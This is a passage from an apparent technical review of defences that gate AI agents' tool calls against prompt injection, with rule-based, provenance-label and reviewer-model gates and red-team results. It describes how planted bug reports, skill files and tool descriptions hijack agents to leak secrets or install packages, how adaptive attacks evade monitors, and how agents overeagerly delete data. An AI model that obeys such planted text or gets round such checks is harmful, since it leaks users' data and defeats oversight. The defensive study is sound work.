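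The detector also has to read what the agent wrote, because the proposed action may be a public comment. Auto mode's solution of removing the agent's prose therefore wouldn't work here, and a hijacked agent may have written much of the detector's input.

By default, the detector runs on the same AI engine as the agent. Two reviewer models in Yang's tests missed the same actions far more often than expected by chance, so a detector and an agent built on one model may well make the same mistakes. Maintainers can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners that search for passwords and known flaws. GitHub's documentation gives no error rates for the detector, so it is hard to judge how much protection the detector adds to the fixed limits.

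Unlike a check on every call, a single verdict at the end lets the detector review all the requested changes together before any of them take effect on GitHub. But a false alarm is more disruptive, because it fails the whole GitHub run, whereas auto mode's agent can retry after one denied call. The detector also doesn't review the commands the agent ran, so the container and firewall have to make those safe.

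### The bug report as a trigger

Suppose the company moves its automation to GitHub Agentic Workflows, and the stranger's issue starts a run that may only add labels and comment on that issue. The maintainer's configuration file is on her own machine, so the agent can't reach it. The agent could read a copy in the repository, but the firewall would block an upload to an unlisted address, and no permitted output sends files anywhere.

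The agent's comment can still leak private information, because anyone can read a comment on a public issue. Before the detector runs, the software removes the values of known secrets from the agent's output, but it looks for exact matches, so it won't recognize other private information, which the detector might catch. The risk is greatest if the maintainers have given the agent a token that can also read private repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that filtering content by its author's standing can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. The safest approach is to give a workflow that reads strangers' issues no access to private repositories.

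A stranger can also influence another run through labels. GitHub suggests using Repo Assist as a gate for agents that modify code, so Repo Assist's decision may determine whether a more powerful agent starts work. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* warns that a label added by automation doesn't make the issue's text trustworthy. Trusting the text because of its label is the same kind of trust escalation that subagents can cause. GitHub recommends restricting workflows that modify code to content from trusted authors or content that maintainers have merged. A maintainer would then have to endorse the stranger's issue before the second agent could read it.

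Even a well-configured workflow can publish something false or unhelpful. GitHub lists this as a remaining risk, noting that the agent may stay within every limit and still produce content that seems legitimate but is inappropriate in context. The list of permitted changes would allow a misleading comment on a bug report, and the detector might miss it too, since the comment needn't contain an obvious injection, a secret or any code. GitHub recommends monitoring and periodic review for such cases.

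For sensitive workflows, maintainers can require a person's approval before the write job runs. GitHub enforces the pause through its own infrastructure, so the agent can't bypass it, and the reviewer sees only output that has passed the detector. Reviewing one finished result instead of dozens of separate commands may reduce approval fatigue. In a project with hundreds of runs, though, the fatigue could easily return.

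Maintainers can also loosen these protections by turning the detector off with a single setting, granting the agent direct write permission, or adding custom jobs that the list of safe outputs doesn't restrict. An agent with direct write permission can change the repository before any detector checks its work, and if a stranger started the run, the stranger's text may have shaped that change.

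## Gates built on rules and on the origin of data

Some gates for ordinary sessions compare each tool call with written rules or with a record of where its data came from. Like GitHub's list of permitted changes, they mostly avoid judging what anyone wanted. Most of them still use a language model somewhere, for example to write the rules.

### Rules that allow almost anything

The simplest gate is a list of commands to allow or deny. In Claude Code, a developer can allow the command that runs the project's tests and deny every command that pushes code. Software compares each command with the list, which takes almost no time. The same command always gets the same result, regardless of the wording of any bug report the agent has read.

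But many users write broad rules. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had created an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule covering a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node, which lets the agent run any program it writes in that language.

Anthropic does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that lets almost anything through. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half had. Either way, the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

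Auto mode suspends these broad rules but doesn't edit the user's settings, so the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Deny rules have the opposite weakness. The same action can take many forms, and a list of forbidden commands covers only the forms its author thought of. The 174 fixed rules that Yang tested missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked.

Both problems come partly from writing one set of rules for every future task. Reproducing a bug and publishing a release need different permissions, but few people would write new rules for each task.

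### ClawGuard's rules for each task

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that writes its rules automatically. Before the agent calls any tool, its own model lists the websites, files and commands that the user's request seems to need. At that point the conversation contains only the request, so no web page or bug report can influence the list. The user can correct these task rules before they take effect. The organization also sets base rules, which override the task rules and can only deny actions. For example, a base rule can protect the folder that holds login keys even if a task rule allows access to it.

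Each tool call then goes through the same steps:

1. Software removes anything in the call that matches the pattern of a known kind of secret, such as an access key.
2. It looks for signs that a command is disguised, for example by encoding. A disguised command goes to the user.
3. It picks out the command, the file paths and the network destinations, and compares each with the base rules and then the task rules. If a deny rule and an allow rule both match, the deny rule wins.
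4. The strictest result decides. One denied part blocks the whole call. If nothing is denied but some part matches no rule, the user has to decide, and the software blocks the call if no answer comes in time. The call runs without a question only if every part is on an allow list.

In the bug report example, the task rules would probably allow the project's folder, the issue's web page and the site that supplies the project's packages. The stranger's address would not be on any list. The base rules that Zhao and colleagues used deny sending data to unlisted destinations, so the gate would block the upload.

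ClawGuard was tested on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with five models. Even without a gate, the models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks placed in web pages and files, so those attacks were a poor test. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions or in "skills" (instruction files that teach an agent a new job) succeeded much more often, since agents normally take instructions from both. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five models.

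| Benchmark | No defence | MELON | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (84 attacks in skill files) | 34.3% | 30.5% | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox (438 attacks in tool descriptions) | 37.9% | 29.7% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench (280 attacks through tool providers) | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden and flags any tool call it still makes. Task Shield is closer to auto mode's classifier because it uses a model to judge whether each action contributes to the user's task. Task Shield did worse than ClawGuard on all three benchmarks, presumably because a poisoned tool description can make a harmful action look like part of the user's task.

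These results show ClawGuard at its strictest, because the test software rejected every request for approval. Under that policy, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance on ordinary tasks. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks succeed when a person answers the requests. Since people approve nearly everything, a real user would probably let the agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks through.

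Agents lost the most useful work on web tasks, where they kept 78.5% of their performance without approvals, compared with 94.9% on coding tasks. A coding task mostly stays within one project, while a web task can lead to sites that nobody could have listed beforehand. Weaker models also wrote worse rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its performance without approvals, and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded involved no suspicious tool call. In one, a skill file presented as company policy contained instructions for the agent to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them. Rules about commands, files and destinations don't cover the biased answer that results.

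Task rules also don't cover every detail of a permitted call. If they allow installing packages from the usual site, they would probably also allow the extra package that the stranger's issue recommends.

### ToolFence and the wrong argument

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) try to close this gap in *ToolFence*. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file. A hostile message from another source gives a different account number. The agent calls the payment tool, as the user wanted, with the right amount but the attacker's account number. A gate that checks only which tool the agent uses would allow the payment.

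ToolFence first has a model turn the user's request into a set of permissions. This model reads only the request and a trusted list of tools. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. A sensitive argument must either match the request exactly or come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. Arguments that don't matter for security, such as the wording of a note, can take any value.

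Ordinary software then checks every call. It allows a call only if all four conditions hold:

allow = (task has reached the right stage) ∧ (tool and effect match) ∧ (arguments match their sources) ∧ (uses left > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In the payment example, the account number doesn't come from the bill, so the third condition fails. After one successful payment, the fourth condition fails too, so an attacker can't get the agent to pay twice.

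No model can foresee every step of a task, so when the agent proposes a call that needs a missing permission, ToolFence has a separate reviewer model decide whether to grant it. If the permission is granted, the agent must propose the call again, and the software checks it like any other call. Tool results can supply argument values but can never create permissions.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with eleven other defences on four benchmarks and four models. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

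| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Best other defence | ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (text in tool results) | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB (tool results and stored memory) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 10.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
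| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The loss of useful work is small, between 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points. The best other defence on ASB and AgentLAB was CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that plans the whole task before reading any outside data, but it completed only 43.1% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. All the defences remain seriously vulnerable to AgentLAB's attacks, which make the harmful step look like a necessary part of the work. The reviewer may then grant too broad a permission.

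Checking the arguments provided most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed that check, attack success on ASB with Llama 3.3 rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. When they removed the reviewer instead, attack success hardly changed, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

The experiment also included a reviewer model that judged every call without any rules. Attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against it, not much worse than the 5.1% against the full system. The rules mainly saved time, since the agent took 1.8 times as long to run with the full system as with no defence, and 3.6 times as long with the reviewer model alone. So this experiment is only weak evidence that rules are safer than a good reviewer model.

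Another test ran 285 unauthorized proposals through increasingly strict versions of the checks. When the gate checked only whthe tool's name was permitted, it let through 89%. With all the checks, it let through five proposals, or 1.75%. Much of this improvement was built into the test, because the researchers had added many proposals that broke the rules on stages and repeat use. All five failures came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The check passed because the number came from the user. Anthropic's internal exercise, in which an employee launched a prompt that someone had emailed, exposed the same problem.

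For the bug report, ToolFence reliably enforces what the first model writes, so the outcome depends on that model's choice. The model could require package names to come from the project's own list of dependencies, which would block the stranger's package. Or it could decide that reproducing a bug means using whatever packages the issue names.

### Testing what caused a call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the agent would have made the same call if outside text had less power to direct it.

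When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard prepares a second version of the session. The user's request and the agent's past actions stay the same, but a model rewrites everything the tools returned. The rewrite is meant to keep the facts while reducing the pressure to act on them. The model turns structured data that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, and it turns commands into neutral descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send it. A stronger setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

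AttriGuard then gives this version to the same agent. If the agent proposes an equivalent call, the original call runs. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model decides whether the call still fits the user's task. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning in place of a result.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of outside text on a call *c*:

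CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability when the text can inform the agent but not steer it. If rewriting the text lowers the probability from 80% to 2%, the control effect is log 40, or about 3.7. If it stays at 80%, the effect is zero. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses one rerun and a yes-or-no comparison instead.

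He and colleagues tested four kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo, and AttriGuard stopped all of them. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it revise its text up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with some of the thirteen defences they compared. PromptArmor uses a model to delete suspected instructions before the agent reads the text.

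| Defence | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | Not tested | 57.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| MELON | 0.3% | 82.0% | 54.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | Not tested | 38.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 67.4% |

The 6.6% is 4 cases out of 61, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16% (Wilson method). With Llama 3.3, the adaptive rate was 9.8%. Both rates are far better than those of the other defences in the adaptive test. But AttriGuard probably didn't make Gemini better at ordinary tasks. The apparent gain is nine tasks out of 92, and Llama's completion rate fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. The reruns also made the agents about three times slower.

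Every successful adaptive attack aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. Many tasks naturally involve looking something up, so the attacker could drop the commanding language and merely mention that the site had more information. The agent still chose to visit the site after the rewriting. The stranger's extra package would probably get through for the same reason. Reading "The text states that this package triggers the bug" is enough to make a helpful agent install it.

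Other researchers got worse results from AttriGuard. He and colleagues report no successful fixed attacks on ASB either, but Li and colleagues measured a 15.3% attack success rate on ASB with the same Llama model. Li and colleagues used a different mix of attacks, and each team ran its competitors' defences itself, so small differences between the published rates probably don't mean much.

He and colleagues also left out tasks where the user hands the decision to outside text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". They removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases for reasons like this. If the maintainer types "do whatever this issue asks", she has asked the agent to follow the issue's instructions, so finding that they caused a call wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

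### Labels that follow the data

ToolFence tracks where individual arguments came from. Information-flow control, a much older idea from computer security, tracks the origin of everything the agent reads. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that recent defences increasingly treat tool safety as an information-flow problem.

Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as

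ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where *z* is anything derived from *x* and *y*, and ⊔ means "the stricter of the two". Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data. Public and private data together make private data.

Since a language model mixes everything in its prompt, the agent's next call takes the combined label of all that it has read so far. The gate compares that label with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues use two policies:

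- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call only if it has read nothing untrusted, and any argument that needs to be trusted must be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

An action that changes something important must satisfy the first policy, and one that sends data out must satisfy at least one of the two. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command line, explains that this lets data go to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision.

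Here are the labels in the bug report example:

| Step | Label of the new material | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer asks the agent to reproduce the bug | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent runs the project and reads the error | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the configuration file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |

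If the agent now proposes the upload, the call fails both policies, because the agent has read untrusted text and the owner of the outside address isn't allowed to read private data. The result is the same whether the agent was hijacked, mistaken or overeager. The persuasiveness of the issue doesn't matter either, because nothing written in the issue can change its label.

The order of events does matter. If, before the agent opens the issue, the maintainer has it send the file to a contractor, the upload satisfies the first policy because the agent has read only trusted material. If she gives the same instruction after the agent has read the issue, the gate stops the upload until she approves it, even though her wishes are just as clear.

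The gate would also stop the agent from installing the extra package, as long as the policy treats installing software as an important action. But it would stop the agent from installing the project itself too, since the agent has already read the issue by then. The maintainer could end up approving much of the work by hand.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the agent. Microsoft offers a version as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the agent only a reference. The agent can pass the reference to another tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the text. The summary is also untrusted, so the software stores it behind its own reference. The agent's own record stays trusted, so the agent can still take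 important actions.

Hiding untrusted text from the agent works well when the agent can plan its actions without reading it, for example when the maintainer asks it to file every new issue in a folder. To reproduce a bug, however, the agent has to read the steps. The original FIDES design lets the agent read the text, but everything it does afterward counts as untrusted.

### Counting the approvals that remain

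Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests treated these systems unfairly. Researchers counted a task as failed if the labels stopped it, while the ordinary agent they used for comparison could act without asking anyone. In practice, many products ask a person before important actions. So they counted how many approvals each agent would need:

approvals = Σ *v*(*t*), summed over the tasks *t* that the agent completed

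where *v*(*t*) is the number of calls in the task that break the policy and so need a person's consent. They also measured the share of tasks an agent can complete with no approvals at all.

Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, so it can plan around them, for example by taking important actions before it opens untrusted text. It can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can read and endorse the email once, and the agent then completes all ten without further questions.

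These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

PRUDENTIA needed far fewer approvals than FIDES and completed slightly more tasks, but this advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES 7.8, although FIDES also completed fewer tasks. Planning around the labels also uses more tokens. On banking tasks with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA used about 17,400 input tokens per task and FIDES about 3,500, though most of PRUDENTIA's were cached and therefore cheaper.

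The approval counts come from sessions without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject any harmful call during an attack. That assumption looks optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might help people pay attention. But an endorsement is a bigger decision than an ordinary approval, because everything the agent does with the text afterwards counts as trusted. A maintainer who skims the bug report and endorses it also endorses the line that asks for her configuration file.

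### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome applies a coarser version of the same idea to websites. Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to origins (roughly, websites) related to its task. Each session has a read-only set, whose pages the agent can read, and a read-writable set, whose pages it can also act on, for example by clicking or typing. Information from either set can flow only to read-writable origins. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model.

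The first version, which Google described in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set, so it presumably could not let the agent read a site without also letting it act there. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks.

A gating function decides which sites belong in the sets. When the agent tries to visit a new site, for instance, a variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether the site is relevant. This model decides without reading the untrusted pages, and the browser enforces its decision. When the agent writes a web address, a separate fixed check allows only known, public addresses, because an address can contain private data.

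A list of allowed sites limits the damage well when the attacker needs to send data to an unrelated site, but much less when the attacker posts on a site that the task requires. The maintainer's comments and the stranger's issue have the same origin because they are on the same issue tracker, so a list of sites can't separate them, though a label on each comment could.

### Where the labels and policies come from

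Where the data labels and policy are correct, information-flow control can guarantee that certain attacks fail, however cleverly they are written. No reviewer model offers a comparable guarantee. But someone has to write the policy for every tool and label every source of data. *SPA* (2026) points out that more detailed policies can express finer distinctions but also make security depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

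This can go wrong when a developer forgets a label. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, the output of an unlabelled tool counts as untrusted and public. Only the "untrusted" part of this default is cautious, although Microsoft calls the whole default secure. In Microsoft's example, the tool that posts comments on public issues has a limit on confidentiality but no rule against untrusted text. If the developer forgot to mark the file-reading tool's output as private, the gate would apparently let the agent post a secret.

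*MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, so they don't follow text that the agent saves to memory. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the memory entry itself, which would help against notes that an attacker planted weeks before the agent reads them.

The opposite problem is that labels accumulate. After enough mixing, every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion." The paper also acknowledges that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, and suggests that signed documents, or code changes from a maintainer whose identity the system has verified, could justify looser limits. That would help with official manuals but not with bug reports, most of which come from people unknown to the project.

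Labels do little to prevent overeager actions in a trusted session. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes too many, no outsider has influenced the agent, and the deletion satisfies the trusted-action policy. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, since a model can also misunderstand its task. A product would still need something like auto mode's classifier to catch those mistakes.

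ClawGuard, ToolFence, AttriGuard and PRUDENTIA also assume that the user's request is genuine. If a stranger's issue took the place of the user's message, ClawGuard would derive its task rules from the issue, and ToolFence would derive permissions from it. ClawGuard's base rules would still apply, because they don't depend on the request.

Labels could handle this case better, because the program that starts the agent usually knows what triggered it. That program could mark the issue's text as untrusted from the start, even though the text is also the task. Every important action in that run would then need a person's approval or a specific exception written in advance. This would resemble GitHub's arrangement, where maintainers list the permitted changes before any stranger can start a run.

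## How gates perform against injected instructions

ToolFence and AttriGuard stopped most of the attacks in their designers' tests, but both are research systems. Some published tests of the gates in commercial coding agents submit harmful actions directly to the gate and measure its false-negative rate. Others attack the agent and the gate together and measure the attack success rate.

### Submitting harmful actions to the gate

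OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on synthetic cases of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data to an outside address. Across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, it denied 90.2%.

They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the actions weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. If so, part of the 9.8% comes from strict labels rather than bad judgment.

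But the explanation covers only how much damage the action would do, not whether the user wanted it. Codex's reviewer had the same tendency in the tests with vague requests, where, because the damage looked small, it approved actions it had rated as poorly authorized. Low expected damage is a decent reason to allow an overeager agent's mistake, but a weaker reason to allow an action an attacker chose, because the attacker had some purpose that the reviewer may not know.

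The 90.2% figure also doesn't show how the reviewer did in the remaining categories. If the three headline categories made up half of all the cases, the reviewer must have denied about 81% of the rest, but only about 63% if they made up three quarters. OpenAI doesn't report the split or the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the actual rate for the rest or a confidence interval.

Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts in March. That rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.7%, because each company wrote its own test cases and many of Anthropic's were disguised. Neither company describes rewriting its cases after seeing the gate's verdicts, as a determined attacker would. Trębacz and colleagues list stronger adversarial pressure among the methods they are still working on.

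### Apollo Research's pilot

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. Its report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes inserting failures of different severity into real coding sessions, running existing benchmarks for monitors, and using a more dynamic form of attack. According to Anthropic, the inserted attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and threats related to AI safety.

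Apollo put harmful actions directly into the record, so it did not have to persuade an agent to propose them. Both companies call this "injecting" attacks, but it is different from prompt injection. The results are still relevant to prompt injection because auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool results, so it can't distinguish a harmful call caused by planted text from one caused by a mistake or inserted by a tester.

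The pilot had three steps:

1. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, with recommendations.
2. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more checked facts about its environment.
3. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

On the held-out set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed. It also missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

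The 2% matters because the old version had caught far more attacks than it missed. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks and caught 880, the new one would still miss about 60 of the 120 and would newly miss about 18 of the 880. Its miss rate would be 7.8%, and the hardening would have introduced nearly a quarter of those misses. The published 7% is slightly lower, perhaps because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen.

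This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, at least those from the same testers. But Anthropic doesn't report how the hardening affected harmless actions, so the classifier may simply have started to block more of everything. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since facts about a repository can also clear a harmless push, but the published results don't rule it out. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of attacks.

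Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the testers designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The real rate could therefore be lower, though it could also be higher against an attacker with more than two weeks to spend.

The pilot also raised a question about how to score a gate. Apollo asks whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early causes more false alarms, while waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the problem. A test that checks only whether the gate blocks the initial change would penalize a gate designed to wait until the agent runs or publishes it.

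### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

For its August article, Anthropic also commissioned an attack test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test covered the whole system, including an agent that read hostile text and then acted. Trajectory Labs kept the 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

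The scenarios all used indirect injection, where the user's request is genuine, so they don't cover an agent whose task comes from a stranger.

| Agent | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| The same models in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |
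| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |

The zero for auto mode is weak evidence that it blocks attacks, because the Claude models had resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only about two attacks left to stop. If that were the true success rate and the attempts were independent, a gate that did nothing would still have about a 13% chance of showing no successes in a second round of 2,160.

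So the test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, and almost no evidence about what auto mode adds.

The Codex results leave more room for a gate to reduce successful attacks. The rates correspond to 137 successful attacks with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a fall of about 69%. But Auto-review also keeps the sandbox, which full access removes, so the sandbox may have stopped some attacks before the reviewer had anything to judge.

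The reviewer's miss rate can't be calculated from these numbers because Anthropic's article doesn't report how many actions reached the reviewer. If the agent had proposed the same 137 harmful actions in both settings, and the reviewer had judged every one, then 42 successes would mean that it missed 31%, which is much worse than the 0.7% or 9.8% in OpenAI's own test. But the true rate could be higher or lower. If the sandbox stopped some attacks, the reviewer was responsible for less of the fall. If some harmful actions took place in the browser without leaving the sandbox, the reviewer may never have received them, and fewer of the 42 were its mistakes.

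Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable on browser tasks, but Trajectory Labs gave both products the same simple browser tools and didn't test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a real product might have.

The comparison between companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. These attacks may have been more effective against the tested Claude models because they are closely related to Opus 4.7, or less effective if Anthropic had since trained its models to resist whatever worked on it. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort.

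The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest versions available on July 17, 2026. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 5 Codex patch that introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. This may be the release Anthropic meant, but the dates are not enough to confirm it.

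### Browser tests with more attacks to stop

A test can show what a gate adds only if a good number of attacks succeed without it. Anthropic's own browser tests come closer to meeting this condition. They use Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, and attacks by professional red-teamers. The agent encounters each attack while viewing a web page, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Each scenario gets 10 attempts.

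Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 129 scenarios, and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for 110. All figures below are for models that reason before they answer.

| Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
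| | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

The most informative result is for Opus 4.8, where about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with auto mode. That drop is too large to be due to chance, so auto mode protects against attacks like these.

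The test doesn't measure how much of the protection comes from the classifier, because auto mode in these tests also includes the probes that scan tool results. If the probes' warnings led the agent to ignore nearly every attack, the classifier would have had almost nothing left to block. Separating their effects would require results for the probes alone and for the classifier alone, and Anthropic publishes neither for the browser test.

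A Cowork user also gains less from turning on auto mode than the comparison suggests, because Cowork always runs the probes. Anthropic switched them off only to measure the unprotected model.

Only one attack got past auto mode in September. It succeeded in a Fable 5 session after a switch to Opus 4.8, which had performed very badly without safeguards in July. When a safety filter blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead of the chosen one. Similar switches accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore make an agent more vulnerable to injection by passing its work to a weaker model. Anthropic describes the successful attacks as low-severity.

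These results are also Anthropic's own, from scenarios it selected. The attacks in the September test came from earlier testing against Opus 4.7, so nobody adjusted them to get past auto mode.

### What zero successes can establish

A run of zeros doesn't show that the true success rate is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate is likely to be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is

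P(no successes) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. With any higher rate, a run of zeros would be even less likely. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times with the same hostile text, so they weren't independent. A model that resists an attack nine times will probably resist it the tenth time too, so the repeats add much less information than new attacks would.

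This effect was strong in the September browser results. Without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 were confined to 10 of the 110 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had the same 2.64% chance of success, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one.

The cautious approach is to count each scenario once, so that the bound applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of 10 attempts would succeed. With no successes in 72 scenarios, this share could be as high as about 4%.

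| Test with no successes | Bound if all attempts are independent | Bound if only scenarios are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, each Claude model (72 scenarios) | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| July browser test, Opus 5 (129 scenarios) | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| September browser test, Fable 5.1 (110 scenarios) | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The 0.4% bound applies only to repeated attempts at these 72 attacks, so the 4% bound is a better guide to how many *new* attacks might work. Pooling the three Claude models raises the number of attempts to 2,160 but doesn't help much in estimating the success rate of new attacks, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

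Both bounds also hold only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what an agent will meet. A real attacker who finds an attack that works will use it again, so a gate can fail repeatedly even if it would block 99% of other attacks.

### When the attacker can adapt

Most of these tests, including Canary's, use fixed attacks. The tests of AttriGuard showed that an adaptive attacker, who uses the system's responses to improve the next attempt, can do far better.

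The Gray Swan figures that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive ones, measure the model's own resistance, with no gate. They also combine two advantages, since the attacker gets more tries as well as a chance to learn. For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

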